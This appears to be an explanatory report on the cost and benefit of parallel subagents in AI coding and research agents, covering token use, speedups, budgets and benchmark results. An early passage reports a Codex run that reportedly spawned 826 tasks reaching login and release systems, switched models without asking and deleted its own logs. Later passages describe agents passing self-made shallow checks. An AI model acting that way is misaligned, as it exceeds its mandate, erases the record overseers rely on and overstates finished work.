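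OpenAI's investigation of wider complaints from the same period suggests another possible cause. From 25 June, developers reported that a single message could use up their allowance. According to Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 30 June that several faults had combined. Automatic code reviews ran too often, and a fault in how Codex split tasks created extra subtasks. Codex also miscounted some usage, so part of the reported 20-to-50-fold increase may be an accounting error. OpenAI rolled back the changes responsible and gave users extra allowance resets. It is unclear whether these general findings explain this particular report. If they do, the extra agents came at least partly from faulty software, and even a user who had asked for modest delegation could have been affected.

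A larger case from July has weaker evidence. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a user asked a test version of Codex to check part of a user interface. Codex created 826 child tasks, which extended to backend infrastructure, login systems and release work, and switched to a more capable model without asking. The user estimated the cost at $78,000. Codex also deleted most of its own logs, so it is practically impossible to reconstruct why it kept creating tasks.

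The account comes from a single user, and at least one of its numbers looks doubtful. Local counters showed 147.9 billion tokens for a group of 104 tasks, or about 1.4 billion per task on average. At that rate, one task would have used more than half as many tokens as all 93 agents in Google's demonstration. The counters may have counted the same text repeatedly, for example each time a task reread its history.

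Cross attributes the incident partly to the lack of a limit on depth or on the number of steps. But a depth limit might have made no difference. If the first agent created all 826 tasks directly, they formed a single layer, which the Codex defaults of June 2026 allowed. A cap of six threads would have slowed the run and given the user more time to notice. A limit on the total would have had to be below 826 to have any effect, and Anthropic permits 1,000 agents in one workflow.

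Runaway costs also occur without any subagents. Vaughan (2026) describes a catalogue of 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026, compiled by a researcher named Khan. In one recurring pattern, an agent retries a failed tool call indefinitely. Khan traces the incidents to frameworks that track token budgets but don't enforce them. Anthropic's size advice and its warning at 25 agents aren't enforced either, so a run can exceed both. Codex now offers an optional token budget that the orchestrator and all its subagents share, which limits their combined work whatever the shape of the tree.

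## What the extra agents cost in tokens and time

When subagents run in parallel, the user pays for all of them but waits only for the slowest. Waiting time is therefore a weaker guide to cost than it is with a single agent, where a longer wait usually means a bigger bill.

### Total work and the critical path

Total work, $W$, is the number of steps that all agents in the tree take together, and $C$ is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. If the orchestrator waits for each batch of subagents before it continues, then

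$$W = m + \sum_{g}\sum_{i} s_{g,i} \qquad\qquad C = m + \sum_{g}\max_{i} s_{g,i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and $s_{g,i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes in batch $g$. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and calls the ratio $W/C$ the idealized speedup.

Suppose an orchestrator takes 15 steps and starts ten subagents in one batch. Nine of them take 20 steps each and one takes 60. The total work is 15 + 180 + 60 = 255 steps and the critical path is 15 + 60 = 75 steps, so the speedup is 255 / 75 = 3.4. The speedup is far below ten because the orchestrator waits for the slowest subagent after the other nine finish. If it had divided the same 240 steps evenly, each subagent would have taken 24, and the speedup would have been about 6.5.

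At ten seconds a step, the user waits 12.5 minutes for the uneven run and pays for 42.5 minutes of work. If the orchestrator started ten more subagents that took 60 steps each, the wait would stay the same, but total work would rise to 855 steps. One request can therefore cost several times as much as another with the same wait.

Speedup compares a run with the same steps done one after another, not with what a single agent would have done, so subagents that duplicate each other's work can raise it. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, extra training of the orchestrator alone raised the speedup from 1.35 to 1.42, but the critical path also grew, from 403 to 422 steps per question.

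The speedups in that study were all modest. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, they ranged from 1.35 to 1.71 times, so roughly 58% to 74% of the steps lay on the critical path. Willison quotes Moonshot AI's much higher figure for Kimi K2.5, a speedup of up to 4.5 times with up to 100 subagents, but this is the vendor's best case.

Steps also differ in length, and coordinating them takes time. In *Orchestra-o1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the wait for a batch as the time its slowest subagent takes plus the time needed to synchronize. If three subtasks take one, one and five minutes, running them in parallel takes five minutes instead of seven, but two minutes of synchronization would cancel the gain.

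### How much more a run uses

The best-known figures on token use come from Anthropic's June 2025 post about its Research system. According to Constellation Research's account of the post, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used about 3.75 times as many tokens as single agents. These figures describe one company's systems with the models of early 2025.

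Users can't easily check the multiplier for their own requests. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compared the published designs of several agent frameworks and found none that measured it for each task. A log can show what the subagents used, but users would have to run the request again with a single agent to see what it would have used.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with subagents available and once without. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800. Average token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The multiplier over a single agent thus seems to have stayed in the same range since 2025, at least for programming.

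The table shows Li and colleagues' averages per task for two of their benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written description, and in ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a working copy. Each cell gives the number with subagents first, then the number without them.

| Tool and benchmark | Tokens (millions) | Shell commands | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, NL2Repo | 8.0 / 2.9 | 155 / 47 | 9.9 / 9.4 |
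| Codex, ProgramBench | 27.1 / 9.2 | 497 / 180 | 24.9 / 23.4 |
| Claude Code, NL2Repo | 8.6 / 6.5 | 335 / 35 | 39.0 / 34.3 |
| Claude Code, ProgramBench | 6.0 / 6.2 | 608 / 68 | 38.9 / 38.7 |
| Kimi Code, NL2Repo | 2.7 / 2.2 | 46 / 24 | 24.4 / 18.4 |
| Kimi Code, ProgramBench | 11.6 / 6.1 | 317 / 133 | 39.9 / 40.1 |

On these two benchmarks and two others, runs with subagents took longer in eleven of twelve comparisons and were only 0.2 minutes faster in the twelfth. Two of the ProgramBench rows are close to a 40-minute time limit, so we can't tell from them which version would have finished first. The command counts suggest that runs took longer because the subagents mostly added work instead of dividing up a fixed amount of it. With subagents, Codex ran about three times as many commands and used about three times as many tokens.

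In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. But the bill depends on total tokens, which rose with every increase in the number of agents.

### Where the tokens go

At each step of an agent's loop, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the model processes the early steps of a long run many times. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a subagent that takes 20 steps processes 210,000 tokens in total, and one that takes 60 steps processes 1.83 million. In the worked example, the one long subagent would process nearly as many tokens as the nine short ones combined.

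By the same arithmetic, splitting the work should save tokens. One agent taking all 255 steps would read 32.6 million tokens, unless its software condensed the history, while all the agents in the tree would together read about 3.8 million. This may be how Claude Code ran nearly nine times as many commands on ProgramBench without using more tokens.

Other multi-agent systems have also used less time or fewer tokens than single agents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an orchestrator and subagents that all ran on a small model answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for a single agent with the same model. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. The two sets of runs covered different tasks, though, so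 that result shows only that multi-agent runs don't always use more tokens.

In most of the measured cases, the tree still uses more tokens because it takes many steps that one agent wouldn't need. Some of the extra tokens are repeated context, since each subagent has to load its instructions and tool descriptions, and often the same documents as other subagents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies this rereading as the main recurring overhead of its design, but doesn't give exact token measurements.

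Codex may repeat much more than that. According to a user in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, it copies most of the parent's conversation into every subagent by default, leaving out items such as the parent's reasoning. The user counted roughly 120 subagents in one long-running thread. If each copy held 50,000 tokens, the copies alone would total about six million tokens.

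How much repeated context adds to the bill depends on token prices, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that loading context is the dominant cost, citing measurements in which agents read two to three tokens for every token they wrote. Input made up most of the tokens in those measurements, but if an output token costs ten times as much as an input token, three input tokens cost only 30% as much as one output token.

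Subagents also repeat each other's exploration. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), the software engineer Garg describes a Claude Code session with four subagents, two of which worked on different files in the same part of a program. Both had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. Garg now recommends giving one subagent all the tasks that need the same background knowledge, even if they could run in parallel.

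In the same session, the orchestrator checked on its subagents twice, and each time a tool returned a full transcript of tens of thousands of tokens, which stayed in the orchestrator's context. If a transcript holds 30,000 tokens and the session continues for 50 more turns, the orchestrator reads 1.5 million extra tokens, while a 100-token summary would add 5,000. The orchestrator estimated that these checks used more tokens than all the duplicated exploration, but Garg had no token counts to confirm it.

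Coordination can use a large share of a system's tokens. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the orchestrator's routing decisions used about 17% to 25% of all tokens in its system on three kinds of puzzle. Designing the team of agents took another 19% to 37%, which left about half for solving the puzzles. The share spent on coordination would probably be smaller on a long research job, because puzzles are short tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the overhead relative to a single agent was 58% when agents worked without communicating and 285% when an orchestrator coordinated them.

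Retries use extra tokens and time that aren't visible in the answer. When a Claude Code workflow restarts a stalled agent, the run's total still includes the tokens from the failed attempt, according to Anthropic. If a script requires a subagent's answer in a fixed format, the subagent gets five attempts by default before the call fails. Relaunching a run after a failure can use even more tokens and time, because agents that had already finished may run again.

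Agents that check other agents' work use extra tokens and time, but users may well want them. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes a system in which one verifier reads every subagent's report and another reads the final answer. With ten subagents, this adds at least eleven model calls, and each failed check sends an agent back to do more research.

### What lowers the bill

Subagents can run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator. In the worked example they take 240 of the 255 steps, so their price determines nearly all of the cost. If each of their steps cost a fifth as much, the run would cost as much as 63 full-price steps instead of 255. A single agent on the expensive model would still cost less if it needed only 50 steps.

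Zhang and colleagues' orchestrator chooses a model for each subtask by weighing each model's abilities against its price and speed. It sends simple searches to cheap models and harder reasoning to stronger ones. In Claude Code, a workflow's subagents use the session's model unless something else assigns one. Someone who picks the strongest model for a difficult question may therefore pay for it on every routine search too. Anthropic advises asking Claude to use a smaller model for stages that don't need the strongest one.

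Reasoning effort can also differ between agents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, letting the orchestrator reason at length reduced its tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question and added 0.6 seconds. Letting the subagents do the same added 6.1 seconds and did not reduce their turns.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of repeated context. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored computation and charges less for the repeated text, roughly a tenth of the normal input price according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). An agent benefits at every step because each request begins with the history of the last one. Subagents can also benefit from each other's cached text if their requests start with the same instructions and tools.

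If twenty subagents start at the same moment, no stored copy of their shared opening text exists yet, so each one incurs the full price for it. To avoid this, Claude Code starts the first subagent in a workflow and holds the others until its response begins, for at most five seconds by default. If the shared opening is 15,000 tokens long, twenty subagents would be billed for 300,000 tokens of it without sharing and the equivalent of 43,500 with sharing, ignoring any surcharge for storing the text.

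Subagents share a cache only if they have the same model, effort level, agent type, tools, output format and working directory. This limits how much a user can save by combining caching with cheaper models, because putting half of the subagents on a cheaper model creates two groups that can't read each other's cache. Cached text expires after five minutes by default. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage, which costs more.

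### What happens when the money runs out

The bill is hard to predict. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites a finding that leading models predict their own token use poorly and tend to underestimate it. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) points out that even afterwards, the user of a commercial system may not know how much of the cost came from model calls, retries or summaries. Claude Code does show each workflow agent's token use during a run, and Anthropic suggests trying a small part of a large task first. A limit is more reliable than an estimate, but limits differ in what they do to subagents that haven't finished.

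Codex offers a token budget that the whole tree of agents shares. According to Vaughan, each response by default counts against the budget as its output tokens plus a tenth of the input tokens the model has to process. If a typical response has 1,000 output tokens and 20,000 such input tokens, it uses 3,000 of the budget, so a budget of 500,000 covers about 166 responses, however many agents there are.

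When the balance reaches zero, Codex lets each agent finish its current response and then aborts it, according to rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*. The tree can therefore exceed the budget by one response per active agent. With ten agents and 2,000 tokens per response, that is about 20,000 tokens, or 4% of this budget. The orchestrator aborts in the same way, so there may be no agent left to combine any results that came back.

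Codex warns the agents as the balance falls, which gives them a chance to finish early. The warnings go only to the models. As of September 2026, Vaughan found no command that showed users the remaining balance.

A shared budget can also be overspent when agents spend at the same time. If ten subagents each check a balance of $10 before any of them spends, and each then spends $5, they spend $50 in total. In an experiment in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a carelessly written counter overspent this way in all 30 trials, while three versions that prevented simultaneous claims on the same money never overspent. Khan's own software reserves money before each call, which avoids the overshoot in Codex, but by default it reserves four to six times what the call ends up costing.

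A per-agent limit on turns or tool calls ends one agent and leaves the others running. The cap of 20 tool calls per subagent in Anthropic's Research system worked this way. Such a limit keeps an agent from looping forever but doesn't bound the total, since 1,000 agents with 20 calls each could still make 20,000 calls. It can also cut off the part of the work that needs the most effort. In the worked example, a limit of 30 steps would stop the long subagent halfway. Total work would fall to 225 steps and the speedup would rise to 5, but the answer would be missing a piece.

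A time limit for the whole run can do more damage. Li and colleagues describe a 40-minute run in which Kimi Code started 20 subagents after 17.5 minutes to rebuild the commands of a biology program. The orchestrator acted as if each subagent had two hours and waited for the whole batch. Only two had reported back when the deadline cut off the other 18. Five of those 18 had already written files, but the orchestrator had no time to check or combine any of the work.

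Subscription plans limit how much an account can use over a period. If a Claude Code workflow reaches that limit, the run normally pauses. According to Anthropic, the affected agents wait, no new ones start, and the run resumes automatically shortly after the limit resets. In some circumstances, and in older versions of the software, the affected agents fail instead.

Pausing preserves unfinished work better than the other limits do, but it controls spending less. A paused workflow can go on to use the next period's allowance without any further action by the user. In Codex, users can also pay to reset their limits immediately, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*.

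### Documented overspending

Khan's catalogue is the most careful record of agents that exceeded what their users meant to spend. The largest loss in it, reported by one user, is about $2,150. Its 110 entries include 63 confirmed incidents, along with requests for spending controls and developers' admissions that these controls were missing. Khan attributes 11 of the entries to delegation among agents and 27 to retry loops, which can occur with a single agent. These counts are approximate because a second person who sorted the entries often chose a different category. Khan searched public bug reports specifically for budget problems, so the catalogue can't show how common such losses are.

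Reports of larger sums have weaker evidence or a different cause. The $78,000 figure for a Codex run in July 2026 is one user's estimate, based on doubtful token counts. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, describes heavy spending on cloud agents, where wasteful work can go unnoticed, but that spending was spread over many requests.

Deliberately long runs are expensive even when nothing goes wrong. Lyu and colleagues told an orchestrator to make aggressive use of up to 20 subagents and to keep working until it ran out its budget of up to 20 hours of agent time. These runs cost about $500 on average, compared with under $20 for runs that ended when the agent considered the task complete. The two kinds of run differ in length as well as in the number of agents, so subagents account for only part of the gap.

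## When parallel subagents improve the result

Subagents that triple the cost of a request are worth using only if the answer gets better or arrives sooner. They should improve the answer because several context windows hold more material than one, each agent can follow a different lead, and no agent has to read through irrelevant results from the others' searches. Experiments have found such improvements for broad searches and for some hard programming tasks, but cheaper changes to a single agent have produced much of the same gain in both areas.

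### Broad searches

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's June 2025 post about its Research system. On an internal set of research questions, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 30 to 57 points or from 45 to 86. According to Anthropic, the system did especially well on breadth-first requests, such as the board list. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* sets the 90.2% beside "15x the tokens", but that multiple compares the system with a chat. The system used about four times as many tokens as a single agent.

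Anthropic also found that token use alone explained about 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, which suggests that the gain came mainly from using more tokens. But a single agent given four times the tokens might not have done as well, because its context window would probably have filled up before it could use them all. The multi-agent architecture may therefore have helped mainly by making the extra tokens usable.

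A single agent can also work around a full window if its software clears old tool results. In Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2.5, the model scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as an ordinary single agent, 74.9% as a single agent with old tool results cleared, and 78.4% as the orchestrator of an Agent Swarm. Clearing old results therefore achieved about four-fifths of the swarm's gain over the ordinary agent. On WideSearch, where the answer is a large table of facts much like the board list, the swarm scored 79.0 and an ordinary single agent scored 72.7.

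### The same budget with and without a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate the effect of architecture from the effect of using more computation. They ran nine models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by the end of 2025, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: an orchestrator with subagents, peers that debated, a mix of the two, and independent agents whose answers the software joined without comparing them. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and gave the single agent more rounds to make up for the team's parallel work.

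The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for the orchestrator with subagents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
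| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The logs show that the extremes differ so much because only some tasks gave each subagent useful work. To analyse a merger, one subagent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can craft a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

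The token budgets may not have been equal. In the study, single agents and orchestrated teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. These results can both be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. In that case, the teams' gain on financial analysis may come partly from the extra tokens, and their losses on PlanCraft look worse because they did badly even with more tokens.

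The study's best-known rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the two benchmarks used to check it, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the statistical term that expresses the rule is no longer significant once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks. Extra agents also don't necessarily help below 45%, since single agents scored well below that on Terminal-Bench and an orchestrator still made results worse.

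Another widely quoted number is the study's error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, compared with 4.4 for an orchestrator with subagents. The researchers estimated from the logs how much extra work coordination failures caused, and 17.2 is a multiple of that quantity. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks. When the researchers compared failure rates directly, the teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification did not predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

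The ranking of the teams is still informative. An orchestrator reads the subagents' results before combining them, so it can notice a contradiction or a missing fact. The rate of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established was 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent. Independent agents made these errors about as often as single agents.

### Building whole programs

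Fixing a bug usually changes a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide among subagents. Building a whole program leaves more, so Lyu and colleagues tested Codex's subagents on 30 such tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. A task's score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes. In one version, the agent worked alone. In the other, an added sentence allowed it to delegate, and it always did, typically starting 7 to 10 subagents. Each run ended when the agent considered the program complete.

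In the table, each cell gives the single agent's figure first. The dollar costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices throughout.

| Benchmark and model | Tests passed | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% / 70.6% | $3.02 / $11.56 | 26.6 / 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% / 77.4% | $5.69 / $18.32 | 39.3 / 40.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% / 71.0% | $1.77 / $5.52 | 18.0 / 24.0 |
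| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% / 84.2% | $5.50 / $14.30 | 60.8 / 52.4 |

Subagents added between 1.2 and 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These small gains are uncertain. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks, a gain became a loss or a loss became a gain when the researchers repeated the comparison. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task, on which the lone agent scored 13.0 and the team scored 87.7. The median gain with that model was 1.5 points.

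Lyu and colleagues also saved each program every five minutes and scored each saved version, which let them compare the two setups at equal times and equal costs. Five minutes into NL2Repo tasks, the setup with subagents passed 47.2% of tests and the single agent 16.9%. After 20 minutes the lead had shrunk to 5.5 percentage points. On ProgramBench, the setup with subagents had no early lead. The benchmarks probably differ because NL2Repo tests each module separately, so a module's tests can pass as soon as one subagent finishes it. ProgramBench tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the file that connects the parts is written. The orchestrator wrote that file after 11.6 minutes, and the single agent after 9.0.

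At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team of agents. With $3 to spend on a ProgramBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.6% of tests alone and none with subagents. That comparison is a little unfair because the team doesn't have a working program yet at $3, but the team took the lead only after spending about four times what a single agent spent in total.

Subagents helped more on difficult ProgramBench tasks. On the ten hardest of the 30 randomly drawn tasks, the median gain was 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the other twenty, it did not exceed 1.7 points with any of the models. On NL2Repo, subagents did not help more on harder tasks.

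### Why one sentence did almost as well

To find out what the subagents contributed, Lyu and colleagues tried to give a single agent the same advantages, starting with checking. On ProgramBench, an agent can check its work by running the original program on any input and comparing the output with that of its own version. On 16 hard tasks, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 56.4% of the hidden tests. Using subagents raised the pass rate by 8.8 points on average and the cost by 275%. Giving the single agent one added instruction about checking raised the pass rate by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%.

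The instruction told the agent to try every command, option and input format of the original program before writing any code, record the exact outputs, and check each one before finishing. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs without the instruction, and in every one the agent made up its own checks and stopped as soon as they passed. Its tests for a tool that manages databases never connected to a database. The instruction gave the agent a much longer list of things to get right, taken from the real program, so it could no longer finish after one successful check. On atlas, another database tool, the instruction raised the score from 47% to 75%, while the version with subagents reached 77%.

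The averages overstate how much the instruction helped on a typical task. Its median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks like atlas account for most of its average gain. It also worked for only one model. It added 0.8 points with GPT-6 Sol and lowered the score by 1.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The instruction also needs a program to compare with. On four NL2Repo tasks, which have only a written description, telling the agent to check every example in the description lowered the score each time.

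It is also unclear how much of the subagents' gains came from extra checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team ran only slightly more comparisons with the original program than the single agent did (a median of 17 against 15.3) and gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it ran almost three times as many comparisons as the single agent and gained 2.8 points. The quality of the checks may matter more than their number, but Lyu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the program the checks covered.

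The researchers conclude that newer models need subagents less because they check their own work for longer before stopping. The drop from 8.8 to 2.8 points supports this, but the ten hard tasks in the random draw, which are among these 16, show the opposite trend. With so much variation between runs, the trend could easily depend on which tasks are included.

### What subagents add in very long runs

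To rule out early stopping as the cause of any gap between agents working alone and agents with subagents, Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks and told the agents to keep going whenever they declared themselves finished. The time limit was 20 hours for agents working alone and, in most cases, 4 hours for agents with subagents.

Each subagent starts with an empty conversation, and that alone helped for a while. The researchers took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, until progress slowed, and either continued the conversation or cleared it every three hours. Over the next hour, the agent with the cleared conversation was ahead in all six comparisons, but by the end it was clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the agent with the old conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed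 no additional tests. The fresh sessions gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. A new team of subagents, started from the same code, raised scores sooner than the fresh sessions did, but no further for the same money.

Teams also wrote better-organized code. On delta, a program for displaying differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines into one file, while the team split its version into 22 files. Delta was the only one of the three tasks on which subagents stayed clearly ahead at equal cost with both models tested. The team had been explicitly told to split the program into modules and test each one. Giving a single agent the same instruction closed at most a quarter of the gap after four hours, so the instruction alone doesn't seem to explain the team's lead. The evidence linking tidy code to a higher score is only suggestive, because it comes from one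 task with one long run per setup.

Dividing a program among agents also creates new ways for it to fail. On solar, a compiler, the GPT-5.6 Sol team finished 20 points behind the single agent. Its orchestrator had added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, and so rejected every import statement. The orchestrator then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the fault. Two repeat runs also finished behind the single agent, mostly for other reasons. In a separate experiment with a Lua interpreter, nine subagents each wrote one library. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests needed a shared component that no subagent had been asked to build.

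A smaller replication used Claude Code with Opus 5.5. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average score fell from 94.4% to 90.5% because the agent team left out code that the tests needed on one task.

### How much depends on the orchestrator

The same subagents can do well or badly depending on which model directs them. *SwarmBench* measures this with 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading sets of files, writing survey articles and finding the cause of a system failure. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, so it had to hand the work to subagents from a shared pool of small models.

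GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 32.8, ninth of ten, although Moonshot AI had trained it specifically to direct subagents. It did relatively well at finding system failures and at a treasure hunt in which subagents had different roles, so its training may have carried over to some kinds of delegation. A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The orchestrators got their lowest grades for combining results, particularly for long articles and large tables. Spending more didn't reliably help, and on five of the eight kinds of problem, some of the cheaper runs were close to the best.

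SwarmBench provides less evidence on whether delegating beats working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model scored both ways, with 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. It did better as an orchestrator on six kinds of problem and worse on two, file downloads and system failures. But as an orchestrator it could also call on other models in the pool, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of delegation. SwarmBench has no score for GPT-5.4 working alone.

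Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a strong orchestrator can make up for weak subagents. It did in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, where a system with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, with subagents of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with subagents of 32 billion. The Google study found the opposite on web research, where strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. Lyu and colleagues also tried cheaper subagents, and the resulting programs were worse than a single agent's and cost more. The results may differ because subagents in the first system mostly ran a search or a short calculation, while those in the other two worked on their own for much longer. If so, using cheap subagents is a sensible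 way to save money on simple lookups but not on substantial work.

That first system also shows that some of the benefit does not come from working in parallel. Its subagents ran one after another, yet it scored 55% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 40% for a single agent with the same model, tools and reasoning. Without reasoning, both scored 20%. The orchestrator saw only a short summary of earlier steps instead of the full history, which may have helped as much as dividing the work.

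### When to split the work and when not to

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, propose a rule that software can apply before any subagent starts. They point out two costs that a single agent avoids. Subagents have to rediscover things that the orchestrator already knows, and someone has to reconcile their results when they have used different terms or formats. For a group of independent subtasks, the rule is to work in parallel only if

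$$\max_i \tau_i + C_{\text{exp}} + C_{\text{align}} < \sum_i \tau_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the expected size of subtask $i$, $C_{\text{exp}}$ is the overhead of rediscovery and $C_{\text{align}}$ is the overhead of reconciliation. The orchestrator estimates sizes in output tokens. Estimates in minutes were unreliable, because models tend to give the time a person would need.

Suppose a user wants a manual with four chapters of 4,000 tokens each, and reconciling them would take 2,000 tokens. One agent would write 16,000 tokens in sequence. With parallel subagents, the user would wait for only 6,000 tokens, one chapter plus the reconciliation, ignoring rediscovery, so splitting is worthwhile. If one chapter has 13,000 tokens and the other three have 1,000 each, the parallel wait is 15,000 tokens, only slightly less than for one agent. Because these estimates are rough, SquidAgent requires a safety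 margin and would probably leave this manual to one agent.

SquidAgent also reduces both kinds of overhead. Its subagents are forks that inherit the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator writes down shared conventions before they start. On nine tasks, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average. However, the rule covers only waiting time, not whether the total bill is worth paying. It also counts only the text that models write, so it fits documents and code better than web research, where searches take much of the time.

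Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to consider folding subagents back into the main agent. According to KIberblick's summary, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), many companies' systems mirror their organization charts, with one subagent for invoices and another for returns, each built by a different team. Details get lost whenever one agent hands work to another, and each team tests its own subagent while nobody measures the overall result. In Anthropic's customer projects, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools only when needed was often better, and usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured about twice the speed. The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these results.

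This advice is mainly about permanent specialists that people design in advance, so it doesn't count against starting 69 temporary subagents for the board list. Some permanent specialists are worth keeping. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that concentrates on the technical problem while a subagent handles the customer's order history. The guide also recommends separate agents when one agent would have to choose among 20 or more tools or follow conflicting instructions. Loading tools on demand can cut token use by up to 85%, which weakens the case for separating agents because of the number of tools.

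The guide mainly recommends dividing work by the knowledge it requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows how the feature works. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. An independent checker is an exception, because it can test a finished program without knowing how it was built. But checkers often run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, much like the single agents in Lyu and colleagues' study. Anthropic's remedy is also an explicit instruction, in this case to run the complete set of tests.

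### Which tasks are likely to benefit

The best sign that parallel subagents will help is that the parts of the task don't depend on each other. A practical test is whether the orchestrator could write every subagent's instructions before any results come in. Most of the board list passes this test, as does a merger with separate questions about filings and regulation. A bug whose cause is unknown doesn't, because each step depends on the result of the last one.

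The parts should also be easy to combine. Sixty-nine lists of names need little more than merging. Parts of a program have to share components and agree on details, so the gain depends on whether someone defines how they connect beforehand and tests the whole program afterwards.

Subagents are also useful when a task takes a lot of reading to produce a short answer. This advantage is smaller than it was in 2025, because all the reading for the board list would now fit into one of the largest context windows. A single agent could still do worse as its window fills up, but clearing out old results might be enough to prevent that.

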